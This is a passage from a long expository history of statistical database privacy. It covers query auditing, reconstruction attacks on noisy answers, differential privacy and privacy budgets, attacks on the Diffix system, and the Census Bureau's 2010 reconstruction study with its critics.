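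The auditor never uses the true answer to decide whether to refuse, so the user could run the same simulation and would get the same result, apart from chance.

Drawing a random database that fits the answers is the difficult step. With two people whose values lie between 0 and 1, every possible database is a point in a square. If the user learns that the two values add up to 1.2, only the points on one line across the square remain possible. With *n* people, the square becomes an *n*-dimensional cube, and each answered sum limits the possible databases to a flat slice of it. The remaining points form a convex shape, one without dents or holes, and efficient algorithms can pick random points from such shapes. The same approach works for log-concave distributions, a broad family that includes the bell curve.

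If two people's values sum to 1.2, neither value can be below 0.2. The probability that a given person is in the lowest fifth of the range falls from 20% to zero, far outside the limits. Larger groups are much safer. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the auditor protects each fifth of the range, and λ is 0.2. The total for ten people then shifts beliefs too far nearly three times in four. The total for 100 people does so about one time in seven, and the total for 1,000 people about once or twice in a million. An operator who allows a risk of 1% over 100 questions can accept about one chance in 10,000 on each, so the auditor would refuse the first two totals and give the third. The auditor is again enforcing a minimum group size, but it now calculates that minimum and takes earlier answers into account.

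Auditing one question can require hundreds of millions of random databases. To judge whether a risk is below one in 10,000, the auditor needs tens of thousands of trials, and each trial may require thousands more databases to estimate the shift in beliefs. Nabar and colleagues warn in their survey that this may take too much computing for very large collections of data, although the sampling methods have been improving. Questions about maximums take less computing when the values are spread evenly.

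The assumption of a shared distribution is harder to justify. The survey gives the example of a user who believes that all men are less than a foot tall. Any true statistic about height would greatly change this user's beliefs, so an auditor that tried to prevent such a change could not release even the average. The shared distribution is meant to represent common knowledge, such as the typical spread of ages or salaries in earlier publications. The proofs treat three distributions as identical: the one that produced the data, the one the auditor assumes and the one in the user's head. The auditors designed by 2008 also required each value to be independent of the others, which is not true of illnesses within a family or salaries within a pay grade. The guarantee also does not cover a user with inside information. Someone who already knows 999 of the 1,000 values can find the last one by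 subtracting them from a total that the auditor classifies as safe.

### How many questions get an answer

An auditor that refuses whenever any possible answer would be dangerous might refuse nearly everything. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) gave a first analysis of how useful auditing could be. The result is encouraging for sums of real numbers over randomly chosen groups of records. On average, the first refusal comes only after a number of questions proportional to the number of records, so a database with a million records can answer about a thousand times as many such questions before its first refusal as one with a thousand records.

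This is because exposing one person requires a combination of answers in which everybody else's values cancel out. As long as there are far fewer answers than people, random groups are very unlikely to produce such a combination. No auditor could do much better, because of the limit of *n* − 1 independent totals. Under the old overlap rule, by contrast, if every group contains a tenth of the records, the number of permitted questions stays roughly the same however large the database is.

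Real users, however, do not choose groups at random. They ask about women, people over 50, or one department, and then about the same group with a few people added or removed, which is how differencing attacks begin. The result also covers only exact disclosure, not close estimates.

A count of refusals also doesn't show which questions the auditor refuses. Nabar and colleagues' survey gives the example of the number of HIV-positive people in a country, which is so general and important that an auditor should always release it. Whether the auditor can do so may depend on what someone else has already asked.

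Suppose a hospital admits a single patient on December 31, and the first user of its database asks what it cost to treat everyone admitted earlier that year. The answer is harmless by itself, but the auditor must now refuse to give the total for the whole year, because subtracting the first answer would reveal the cost of treating the last patient. The first user may not have foreseen this, but a malicious user could deliberately make important totals unavailable by asking for each of them with one person missing.

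Separate histories for each user would prevent this, but then users could pool their answers. The survey notes that with a shared history, some users may get more than their fair share of refusals. The probabilistic auditor's guarantee also covers only *T* questions, which all present and future users must share if they share a history. A simulatable auditor of exact sums leaves refused questions out of its history, so they don't use up any of the answers it can give. An operator can also reserve the most important totals by entering them in the history before the database opens. The auditor will then refuse any question that conflicts with them, but somebody has to decide in advance which totals matter most.

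### Refusing less often

Simulatability is enough to stop refusals from leaking, but a less strict condition can also work. In the earlier example of three numbers that add up to 15, an auditor could refuse to give the largest number whenever it is 8 or less, and answer otherwise. This auditor is not simulatable, because it looks at the true answer, but a refusal shows only that the largest number is between 5 and 8, which does not determine any of the three. If the numbers are 2, 4 and 9, the user gets an answer that a simulatable auditor would have withheld.

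Such a refusal does contain some information, and the auditor has to take it into account from then on. In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014) propose an auditor that works out everything a user could infer from each refusal and combines it with the earlier answers when it checks the next question. In the example with values between 0 and 100, it would have recorded that the first two values were both very low or both very high, and so could have recognized that the sum of 50 was dangerous. The method covers sums, maximums, minimums and deviations in the same query history. Lu and colleagues express the checks as convex optimization problems, which can often be solved efficiently.

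Recording what a refusal reveals protects only later answers. In the opening example, the refusal itself caused the compromise, so an auditor also has to refuse enough harmless questions to keep each refusal ambiguous. Mixing types of question reintroduces the computational difficulty that Chin had found with sums and maximums.

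## 2003 to 2006: reconstruction from noisy answers and the move to differential privacy

An operator who adds error to every answer never has to refuse a question, so refusals can't leak information. But nobody had worked out how much error was enough to protect the data. Denning's random samples had made attacks longer without preventing them. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a user who may ask enough questions can rebuild nearly the whole database if the errors are small, however the operator chooses them.

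In their model, each of *n* people has one secret bit, such as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The user picks any group and asks how many of its members are ill. The reply may be wrong by up to some limit *E*. *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) gives the example of a true count of 1910 that the operator reports as 1914 or 1907. The attack succeeds if the user ends up with the correct diagnosis for almost everyone. This standard of failure is deliberately extreme, since no one could call a database private if strangers can reconstruct it.

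*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains that a question can define its group by facts the user already knows, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, instead of by name. The attack works if such facts distinguish people well enough.

### Asking every possible question

Suppose the user asks about every possible group, of which there are 2ⁿ, and then rules out every possible list of diagnoses that disagrees with any answer by more than *E*. The true list always remains, and Dinur and Nissim proved that any other remaining list is wrong about at most 4*E* people.

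To see why, suppose a list shows more than 2*E* ill people as healthy. One of the user's questions covered exactly those people. Their true count is more than 2*E*, so the answer was more than *E*. The list puts their count at zero, which is more than *E* away from the answer, so the user has struck it out. The same reasoning rules out any list that shows more than 2*E* healthy people as ill. A surviving list can therefore be wrong about at most 2*E* people in each direction. The user doesn't need to know which question ruled out which list.

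With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 500, or 5% of the database, every surviving list is right about at least 8,000 patients. The theorem guarantees this for every database, including one where half the patients are ill and a list that marked everyone as healthy would be right about only 5,000. The guarantee is unimpressive for a rare disease, because the all-healthy list would then be right about more than 8,000.

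Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ questions, but according to Dwork and Yekhanin, the result still rules out a procedure many statisticians had hoped for. The procedure would convert confidential records, once, into a safe public version that researchers could use to answer any later question accurately. If the public version can answer every question accurately, an attacker with enough computing power can use it to reconstruct the records.

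### Asking random questions

Dinur and Nissim's other attack needs far fewer questions but more accurate answers. The user chooses each group by tossing a coin for every patient. About *n* log² *n* such questions are enough if the errors are well below √*n*. For 10,000 patients, that means roughly a million questions and errors well below 100.

The square root arises because mistakes partly cancel out in a random group. If a list of 10,000 patients wrongly marks 500 as ill and another 500 as healthy, a random group will contain some of each. The list's count of ill patients in the group will then typically differ from the true count by about 16, which is half the square root of the 1,000 total mistakes.

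If the database's errors never exceed 5, a list can fit an answer only when its count is within 10 of the true one. A list with 1,000 or more mistakes comes that close on fewer than half of all questions, so its chance of fitting the answers to 20,000 random questions is less than 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so it is almost certain that no list with that many mistakes fits all the answers and that any list that does fit is right about more than 90% of the patients.

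The argument fails when errors can be as large as 100, because random questions would then eliminate hardly any lists. If half the patients are ill, even a list that is wrong about every patient typically gives counts only about 50 away from the true ones.

The user can't search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ lists, so the attack instead allows each patient's entry to be any fraction between 0 and 1, uses linear programming to find fractions that fit all the answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1. Dinur and Nissim proved that the rounded list is also right about almost every patient.

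Their theorem is asymptotic. It describes what happens as *n* grows while the errors grow more slowly than √*n*, so it doesn't imply that with 10,000 patients an error of 90 is dangerous and an error of 110 is safe.

### Sharper attacks

In 2008 Dwork and Yekhanin replaced the random questions with a fixed set that makes reconstruction much faster. In a four-patient example of the method, all except the second patient are ill, and the operator adds a small error to each count.

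| Patients in the question | True count | Reported count |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 3.4 |
| First and third | 2 | 1.8 |
| First and second | 1 | 1.3 |
| First and fourth | 2 | 2.2 |

The user doubles each pair's count and subtracts the total, which estimates how many more cases that pair has than the other two patients. The results are 0.2, −0.8 and 1.0. To estimate the first patient's bit, the user adds all three differences to the total and divides by four, which gives 0.95. The user estimates each of the other bits the same way, but subtracts the differences for pairs that leave that patient out. This gives 0.35, 0.85 and 1.25. Rounding the four estimates gives the correct bits, 1, 0, 1 and 1.

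The groups are chosen so that everybody else's bit cancels out exactly, while the errors partly cancel. The same pattern works for larger databases. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, shows that with 2*n* questions about a database of *n* people and errors of up to *E*, the user's list is wrong about at most 16*E*² people. For 10,000 patients and errors of up to 7, that is at most 784 mistakes, so more than 92% of the list is correct. With errors of up to 25, the bound reaches 10,000 and no longer guarantees that any of the list is correct. The bound doesn't depend on *n*, so with errors of up to 7, the list for a database of a million people would also contain at most 784 mistakes.

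Dwork and Yekhanin report that their attack takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, compared with *n*⁵ log⁴ *n* in the worst case for the 2003 attack. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constant factors, that is about a hundred thousand steps compared with nearly 10²⁴.

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar showed in 2007 that making some answers wildly wrong doesn't stop an attacker if those answers make up less than about 23.9% of the total and the others have errors well below √*n*. The attack's questions gave each person a random weight instead of including or excluding them. Dwork and Yekhanin's paper adds an attack that tolerates wild errors in almost half the answers and targets one person at a time, with a number of questions that doesn't grow with the database. However, it works only if the errors in the remaining answers are very small compared with the weights.

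No attack can tolerate more than that in general, because an operator could answer half the questions from the true records and the other half from a copy in which every diagnosis is reversed. A user could not tell which set of answers was true.

OpenDP's *Reconstruction*, a worked demonstration, tries the basic attack on a sample of about 100 people from a US census survey. The attacker knows 13 facts about each person, including age, sex and education, and wants to find out who is a citizen. The attack recovers everyone's citizenship from exact answers to twice as many random questions as there are people. It still recovers 95% when the operator adds random errors with a typical size of 2. Once the typical error passes 10, the square root of 100, the attacker does no better than the 60% anyone could get by guessing the more common answer for everybody.

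The demonstration also shows that a larger error doesn't always give more protection. Rounding every count to the nearest 20 cut the attacker's success to 55%, but rounding to the nearest 40 left it at 73%. The average count was about 20, so rounding to 20 made nearly all the answers the same, while rounding to 40 split them between 0 and 40, which revealed which groups had more citizens. Researchers later used reconstruction against a commercial product and against published census tables.

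### Preventing reconstruction is not enough

Each of these attacks needs at least about as many questions as there are records to rebuild a whole database. Between 2003 and 2005, Dinur, Nissim, Dwork and others showed that an operator who allows far fewer questions can protect the records with errors well below √*n*. These errors are smaller than the chance variation in a random sample of *n* people.

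But a database can expose people even if nobody can reconstruct it. Cohen and colleagues describe a database that discards a random half of its records and answers from the rest. Nobody can reconstruct 75% of the original, because half of it no longer affects the answers, but exact counts could still reveal everything about the people in the remaining half. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's DNA can use a genetic study's published averages to tell whether that person took part, which can be sensitive if everyone in the study has the same disease.

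Blocking one kind of attack at a time leaves the operator exposed to the next. Cryptographers instead define security and then prove that a method meets the definition. To do the same, database researchers had to decide what an operator could promise.

### Why no useful database can reveal nothing

The natural privacy guarantee, which the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977, is that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, presented a proof, developed with Moni Naor, that no useful database can provide this guarantee.

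Her example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose her exact height is secret and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Somebody knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact reveals little by itself, but anyone who also has the database can calculate her height. The database publishes only averages over large populations, and Gross need not be in it.

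Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, prove that the same thing can happen with almost any secret and any useful release. Their proof constructs suitable auxiliary information. For example, suppose that a database will publish how many Lithuanian women have a certain disease, and that nobody who hasn't seen the records can predict whether the number will be odd or even. Someone who has seen them tells an attacker, "Terry Gross is ill if the number is even and healthy if it is odd," swapping "ill" and "healthy" if necessary to make the statement true.

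The statement reveals nothing about her health until the number is published, because the attacker can't predict whether the number will be even. Once published, the number acts as a key that decodes the statement and reveals the secret. Dwork and Naor extend the method to longer secrets by extracting more random bits from the answers.

Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent this. Noise that changed an answer by one would turn an even number into an odd one, so Dwork and Naor use a more elaborate code that gives the same key from any two sets of answers that are close enough. An operator could defeat the code by adding so much noise that the answers were no longer useful. A database that told users nothing they didn't already know would contain no key. Encryption can provide a guarantee like Dalenius's because an eavesdropper, unlike a database's users, is not meant to learn anything.

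Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", since the informant has to know the secret and choose to encode it. The theorem shows that no operator can guarantee that such disclosures won't happen, but it doesn't show that they are common. The height example needs no informant with access to the records.

### A promise about one record

In the height example, Terry Gross's secret would have been revealed whether or not she was in the database, so withholding her record could not have helped her. An operator could still promise that adding her record would make almost no difference to what happened to her.

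Dwork, McSherry and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006; journal version 2016). Let *M* be a randomized method of answering questions. Let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person's record. *M* is *ε-differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

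P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the outputs can depend on any one person's record. If ε is 0, the outputs have the same probabilities with or without the record, so they can't depend on anyone's data. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing a person changes the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. The limit applies in both directions because either database can be *D*.

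Suppose that, without Terry Gross's record, there is a 10% chance that the published figures will lead an insurer to refuse to cover her. With ε at 0.1, if her record is included, that chance stays between 9.0% and 11.1%. The limit applies to every consequence of the answers, including those nobody foresaw.

Differential privacy makes no assumption about what users believe or know, because its probabilities come only from the operator's random choices. Kenthapadi and colleagues' 2005 auditor, by contrast, needed a probability distribution for the records and assumed that users believed in the same one. Differential privacy's limit on what an answer can reveal holds even for an attacker who knows every other record and wants to find out whether one more person is in the database. If that attacker starts with an estimate of 50%, an answer with ε at 0.1 leaves the estimate between 47.5% and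 52.5%.

The definition compares probabilities by their ratio because comparing them by their difference would allow some very harmful methods. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients publishes each patient's full file with a probability of one in 10,000. Adding a patient changes the probability of any result by at most 0.0001, yet the hospital exposes one patient completely on average. Under the ratio, no value of ε permits this method, because a patient's file has some chance of appearing if it is in the database and none if it isn't. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues call the method a "lottery" that sacrifices a few people each time.

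### Adding noise to a count

An operator can make a count differentially private by adding random noise from a *Laplace distribution*, which is highest at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. At scale *b*, the likelihood of an error *y* is proportional to e^(−|*y*|/*b*). Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proved that a scale of 1/ε is enough for a count, because adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1. If ε is 0.1, the scale is 10.

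In the insurer's database from the first example of differencing, 418 employees have a stigmatizing condition if the new recruit has it, and 417 if not. With noise of scale 10, the chance that the operator reports 430 or more is 15.1% in the first case and 13.6% in the second. The ratio is 1.105, the permitted limit. For any other possible reply, the ratio is the same or closer to 1. The employer can still ask for both counts and subtract, but will learn very little about the recruit from the difference.

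Half of all replies at this scale are within 7 of the true count, and 95% are within 30. The size of the noise doesn't depend on the size of the group. An error of 30 hardly matters to a researcher counting 10,000 cases, but it makes a count of 20 useless.

For other statistics, the noise has to be scaled to the *sensitivity*, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer. In the twelve-person college database from *The Tracker*, the true salary total is 194 thousand dollars. If nobody can earn more than 25 thousand, one person can change the total by up to 25 thousand, so at ε = 0.1 the noise needs a scale of 250 thousand, which is more than the total itself. For a company with 100,000 employees in the same pay range, the same noise would be negligible compared with the total.

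Releasing a whole table of counts can cause no more privacy loss than releasing one count. If an operator divides patients into ten age bands, adding one patient changes only one of the ten counts, so noise of scale 10 on each count keeps the entire table within ε = 0.1.

### The privacy budget

Differential privacy also lets the operator add up the leaks from separate answers. If one answer has a limit of ε₁ and another has a limit of ε₂, the two together have a limit of ε₁ + ε₂, a property called *basic composition*. Because the noise in each answer is independent, the probability of a given pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratios therefore multiply too, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

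The operator can therefore set a total, called the *privacy budget*, and subtract each answer's ε from it. Ten counts at ε = 0.1 use up a budget of 1, and the operator then has to stop answering. By that point, the attacker who started at 50% could have reached at most 73%.

The sum holds even if users choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. It also accounts for the averaging attack that had troubled the designers of earlier systems. A user who asks for the same count ten times and averages the replies reduces the typical error from about 14 to about 4.5, but all ten answers count toward the sum. The operator doesn't have to recognize them as answers to the same question in different words.

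The same addition works across separate organizations. If two hospitals treat some of the same patients and each releases statistics with ε = 0.5, the total privacy loss for a patient of both is at most 1, even if the hospitals never coordinate. Miklau and Suciu's perfect secrecy had protected against combining releases by forbidding nearly every useful one, whereas differential privacy allows small leaks and bounds their total.

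### Getting more from the budget

Under basic composition, giving 1,000 counts within a budget of 1 leaves only 0.001 for each, so the noise needs a scale of 1,000. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that no better formula is possible if the guarantee has to cover every outcome. But the worst outcomes are extremely rare. When one person's record raises every count by one, the full leak occurs only if all the noise values fall on the same side, which has about a one in 1,000 chance with ten answers.

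*Advanced composition*, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan introduced in 2010, takes advantage of this by allowing a small probability δ (delta) that the limit fails. In Steinke's version, *k* answers at ε each have a total limit of

ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + ½ε²*k*

Suppose δ is one in a million. For ten answers at 0.1 each, the formula gives 1.71, which is worse than the simple sum of 1. For 1,000 such answers, it gives 21.6, while the simple sum is 100. An operator who wants 1,000 counts within a total budget of 1 can use noise with a scale of about 169, instead of the 1,000 required under the simple sum. When there are many questions, the noise grows roughly with the square root of their number instead of in proportion to it.

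A method that publishes each person's file with probability δ meets the relaxed definition, so δ must be much smaller than 1/*n*. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gave the exact limit on total privacy loss for any number of answers with equal values of ε and δ. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes later work that gives tighter limits when the operator knows more about each method.

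Some methods can answer far more questions by using earlier answers to help with later ones. The operator keeps a public estimate of how many people have each possible kind of record. If the estimate already gives nearly the right answer to a question, the operator gives the user that answer, which uses little of the budget. If not, the operator uses more of the budget to produce a noisy answer, then corrects the estimate with that answer. Each correction improves later answers, so only a limited number are needed.

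According to Dwork, Smith and colleagues, such methods can answer about 2 to the power σ²*n*/√*d* counts for *n* people with *d* yes-or-no facts each, where σ is the error as a share of the database. With a million people and 16 facts, and ignoring constant factors, an error of 1% allows about 34 million counts, and raising the error to 2% allows 2¹⁰⁰. Accuracy therefore falls very slowly as the number of questions grows. However, computing time is a drawback because the estimate has to cover every possible kind of record, of which there are 65,536 with 16 facts and more than a trillion with 40.

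### What the operator no longer has to judge

An auditor has to check each new answer against the whole query history, which can be computationally intractable. With differential privacy, the operator only needs to know how much one record can change the answer and how much of the privacy budget is left. A question about one named patient needs no special treatment, because noise of scale 10 hides a count of 0 or 1.

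The operator can also publish the method, including the amount of noise, and needs to hide only the random values. A refusal reveals nothing about the records, because it depends only on the budget. If every count subtracts 0.1 from the budget, users can predict when the database will stop answering.

The guarantee also means that no calculation on a released answer can extract more about a person than the limit allows, even if it uses facts or computers that didn't exist when the answer was given. The operator doesn't have to foresee later questions either, because each will draw on the same budget.

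However, a fixed budget eventually runs out. As with an auditor's history, early users can exhaust a shared budget, and users with separate budgets can pool their answers. The operator also holds the true records, so people have to trust the operator as well as the method.

### Smoking and lung disease

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from learning general facts, even when this harms someone. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is known to smoke. After a medical study finds a strong link between smoking and lung disease, her insurer concludes that she is at high risk and raises her premium.

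The study has harmed Alice, but it would have done so even if she had not taken part, because the researchers would have found the same link and the insurer would have drawn the same conclusion. This would count as a disclosure under Dalenius's promise but not under differential privacy, because finding such links is the purpose of the study. A guarantee that prevented Alice's insurer from learning that smoking causes disease would also prevent her doctor from learning it.

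The protection also weakens for facts that several records share. For a group of *c* people in the database, the limit is *c* times ε. At ε = 0.1, the ratio can be as high as 1.65 for a family of five. For 100 people it can exceed 22,000, which is no protection. An operator therefore needs another method to hide something visible in many records, such as the location of a military base where hundreds of the people in the database work. Hiding dangerous knowledge also requires another method, because such knowledge usually does not depend on any one person's record.

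### Objections about accuracy and the choice of epsilon

Critics object that noise makes statistics less useful, especially for small towns and rare diseases, where an error of 10 or 20 may be larger than the count. Dwork, Smith and colleagues reply that the operator must already accept errors of this order to prevent reconstruction. When there are about as many questions as records, the error needed to defeat reconstruction and the error needed for differential privacy both grow with √*n*. They therefore say that differential privacy's additional protection requires no extra error.

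The match holds only up to constant factors, and these can be large. In Dwork, Smith and colleagues' analysis of noise drawn from a bell curve, an operator who gives 10,000 counts can use a typical error of about 707. An attacker then has no test for whether someone's record has been changed that is right more than 53% of the time both when it has and when it hasn't. With 10,000 records, that error is 7% of the database. The explicit version of the 2008 attack is certain to succeed only when errors stay below about 8. Neither result settles whether the records are safe when errors fall between those two figures.

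Larger databases lose much less accuracy, proportionally. The same 10,000 counts over a million records would need the same error of 707, which is only 0.07% of the database. Many databases are also samples from a larger population, so researchers already have to allow for chance error in their counts. Neither point helps someone who needs an accurate count for a village of 200 people, because such a count depends heavily on individual records, which the method is designed to hide.

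Others object that the definition doesn't tell the operator which ε to choose. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues say it is "chosen by policy". Designers in cryptography can make leaks negligible, but a database that did so would no longer be useful. The mathematics rules out only the extremes. If ε were one in a million, removing all 10,000 records from a database would change the probability of any answer by at most about 1%, so users would learn almost nothing about the population. If ε were 10, one record could make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee would offer very little protection. Dwork, Smith and colleagues recommend a small constant no larger than 1.

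Earlier methods also left such choices to the operator, including the minimum group size and the change in belief that an auditor would allow. An advantage of ε is that it has the same meaning for every kind of question and adds up across them, so people can compare two systems or see how much privacy loss an extra table would add. They still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. As Steinke points out, dividing the budget also requires a value judgment, since making one statistic more accurate leaves less of the budget for the others.

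## From 2018: reconstruction and inference attacks on systems in use

In *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, Cohen and Nissim (2019) reconstructed data from a commercial system designed to protect it. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. The reconstruction theorems of 2003 described idealized databases, so a company selling privacy software could regard them as no threat to its product. Cohen and Nissim's attack answered a legal argument that such a company could make. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) considers only "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify people, and the company could argue that a purely theoretical attack doesn't qualify.

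### Diffix

The company Aircloak offered Diffix as a layer between an analyst and a confidential dataset. Aircloak promised unlimited questions with very little error, which a privacy budget would not allow. Diffix combined restriction with perturbation. It withheld small counts, altered extreme values and rejected many kinds of query, including any that used "or". It also added random noise to each count, and each extra condition in a query added another layer of noise with a typical size of 1. The noise depended on the wording of the query and the records it covered. Limits on mathematical operators made it harder to remove the noise by rewording a question many times and averaging the replies, the weakness Denning had found in her own random samples. Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had evaluated Diffix and found it met the GDPR's standard of anonymity.

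From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim chose a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank and tried to work out which loans had a certain status. Their method needed counts over random groups of clients. Describing such a group would normally take a long list of conditions, to which Diffix would add a lot of noise, so Cohen and Nissim wrote a single condition that worked like a coin toss. In one query, they multiplied each client's number by 2, raised the result to the power 0.7, and included the client only if the third decimal digit was below 5. Varying the arithmetic gave them 3,500 different groups.

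The noise in each answer had a typical size of 4. Linear programming recovered the status of every loan in all four ranges of client numbers they tried, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. The noise was less than half the square root of the number of loans in each range, so the theorems were good reason to expect the attack to succeed. In simulations with 100 records and 2,550 queries, average accuracy stayed above 95% until the typical error reached 7. A personal laptop solved each problem in under four seconds.

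The rules of the challenge helped the attackers by giving them complete copies of the data, and the attack relied on knowing which client numbers existed. To test whether an attacker could find those numbers without being given them, Cohen and Nissim simulated Diffix's answers for a range of about 100 possible numbers. They found 11 of the 12 numbers in use and included no wrong ones, although they had used exact counts to choose a suitable range. They also worked on small sections of one table, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would take to reconstruct a database of millions.

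Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible score. It later announced that only two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both problems. The fixes placed new restrictions on the query language, and Cohen and Nissim had not examined them. Such restrictions can block one way of describing random groups, but the same mathematics can still be used to attack a system that gives unlimited, accurate answers about enough different groups.

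*When the Signal Is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2019) showed that Diffix's noise could itself leak private information. Part of the noise depended on who was in the query set, so two queries covering the same people shared some of their noise, while a difference of one person changed it. An attacker who already knew several facts about someone could compare pairs of queries and infer from the pattern of errors whether that person had a private attribute. On four real datasets, the attack worked against at least 93% of the people and was right between 93% and 97% of the time, with a median of 304 queries per person. Kenthapadi and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of leak in refusals that depended on the confidential records.

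### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau carried out the largest known reconstruction on its own publications from the 2010 census. It had swapped some households between locations to protect the data, then published more than 150 billion statistics. Many described single census blocks, the smallest census areas, some of which have only one resident. The Bureau considered individual records much more dangerous to release than tables, so it released only a 10% sample of them, with no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

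Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether tables really were safer. They took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and searched for individual records that would add up to them. A block in Yankton, South Dakota, with only one resident shows the principle. One table gives the resident's race as white, another adds that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and another that he is not Hispanic. Together, the tables give his census record on every characteristic in the study (block, sex, age, race and ethnicity), except for his exact age.

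For larger blocks, a computer must solve equations in whole numbers. Auditing such equations is intractable in the worst case, but commercial software found solutions for the whole country. Abowd and colleagues also calculated how much any two solutions could differ. In 70% of populated blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables when age is grouped into 38 bands. Anyone can confirm this from published data alone. Across all 308.7 million people, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the file behind the tables.

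That file included the swaps, so even an exact copy of it could be wrong about a person's real answers. When the researchers compared their reconstruction with the original responses, 91.9% of the records matched when age was grouped into bands, and 46.6% matched when age had to be exact.

Reconstructed records have no names, so the researchers took names from commercial databases from around 2010, which also listed addresses, sexes and birth dates. If a person in those databases matched a reconstructed record on block, sex and age, the simulated attacker assigned the record's race and ethnicity to that person. This produced 166 million attempted identifications, of which 68 million, or 41.2%, were correct. The commercial data were poor, with only 37% of usable records agreeing with the census on the person, block, sex and age band. When the researchers gave the attacker accurate identities,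 blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, 77.9% of attempts were correct.

### Was it better than guessing?

John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the early results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to the blog post *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). Critics replied that chance and ordinary knowledge of a neighborhood could explain much of the attack's success.

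In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper compared the bureau's reconstruction with a randomly simulated population. In a block with many residents, an invented 40-year-old woman will often match a real one by chance. Matching race as well is only a little harder, because neighbors tend to be of the same race. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Francis made a similar argument with real census data in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). He called his method a "non-attack" because it used only the kind of statistical inference that a census is meant to support.

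The Bureau's own figures confirm the critics' point about the national totals. With the commercial data, guessing the most common race and ethnicity in the block was right 45.9% of the time, more often than the reconstruction was.

Abowd and colleagues replied that the totals measure the wrong thing. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as white in 2020, a guess that a particular resident is white will probably be right whether or not that resident answered the census. Like the insurer's conclusion about Alice the smoker, the guess does not depend on the resident's own record.

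Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. Guessing "white" for everyone is 90% accurate but wrong about the Asian resident. If she is the only woman in her thirties on the block, the published tables can reveal her race to anyone who knows her address, sex and age. Nobody could infer it from the tables if they left out her record.

The researchers therefore looked separately at people like her, the most exposed group. Each differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, was the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block whose tables had a single solution.

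| Source of the inferred race and ethnicity | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | Most exposed, commercial data | Most exposed, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in the block's proportions | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

The percentages are shares of attempted identifications. With accurate data, the most exposed group contained 3.36 million people. The attacker attempted 2.42 million identifications and got 2.30 million right.

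The critics were right that 68 million correct identifications are not 68 million leaks. But their comparison averages in people who resemble their neighbors, so it hides what happened to about 1% of the population. A confidentiality promise covers that 1% too, and people who stand out locally may have the most reason to care about it.

Even for this group, the study leaves some questions open. The most accurate attacker file came from the census, and no outsider would have had an exact copy. An attacker would also need fieldwork or a survey to estimate how often swapping had made an inference wrong. The attack inferred race and ethnicity, which a neighbor might already know. Abowd and colleagues point out that other published tables could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a couple is of the same sex or a child is adopted, but they did not reconstruct those tables.

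In a 2023 study using 2010 census data and a later Census Bureau survey, Dick, Dwork and colleagues generated many possible reconstructions and ranked the resulting records by how likely each was to be real. An attacker could then concentrate on the most reliable ones. The reconstructions were much more accurate than guesses based on the population from which the data came, so general knowledge of that population could not explain the results. FCW's *Census Bureau data susceptible to ‘reconstruction attacks’ exposing individual data, report claims* (2023) reports that the attack could run on commercial laptops. A highly ranked record is still anonymous until someone links it to a name.

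### From noise to a ban on noise

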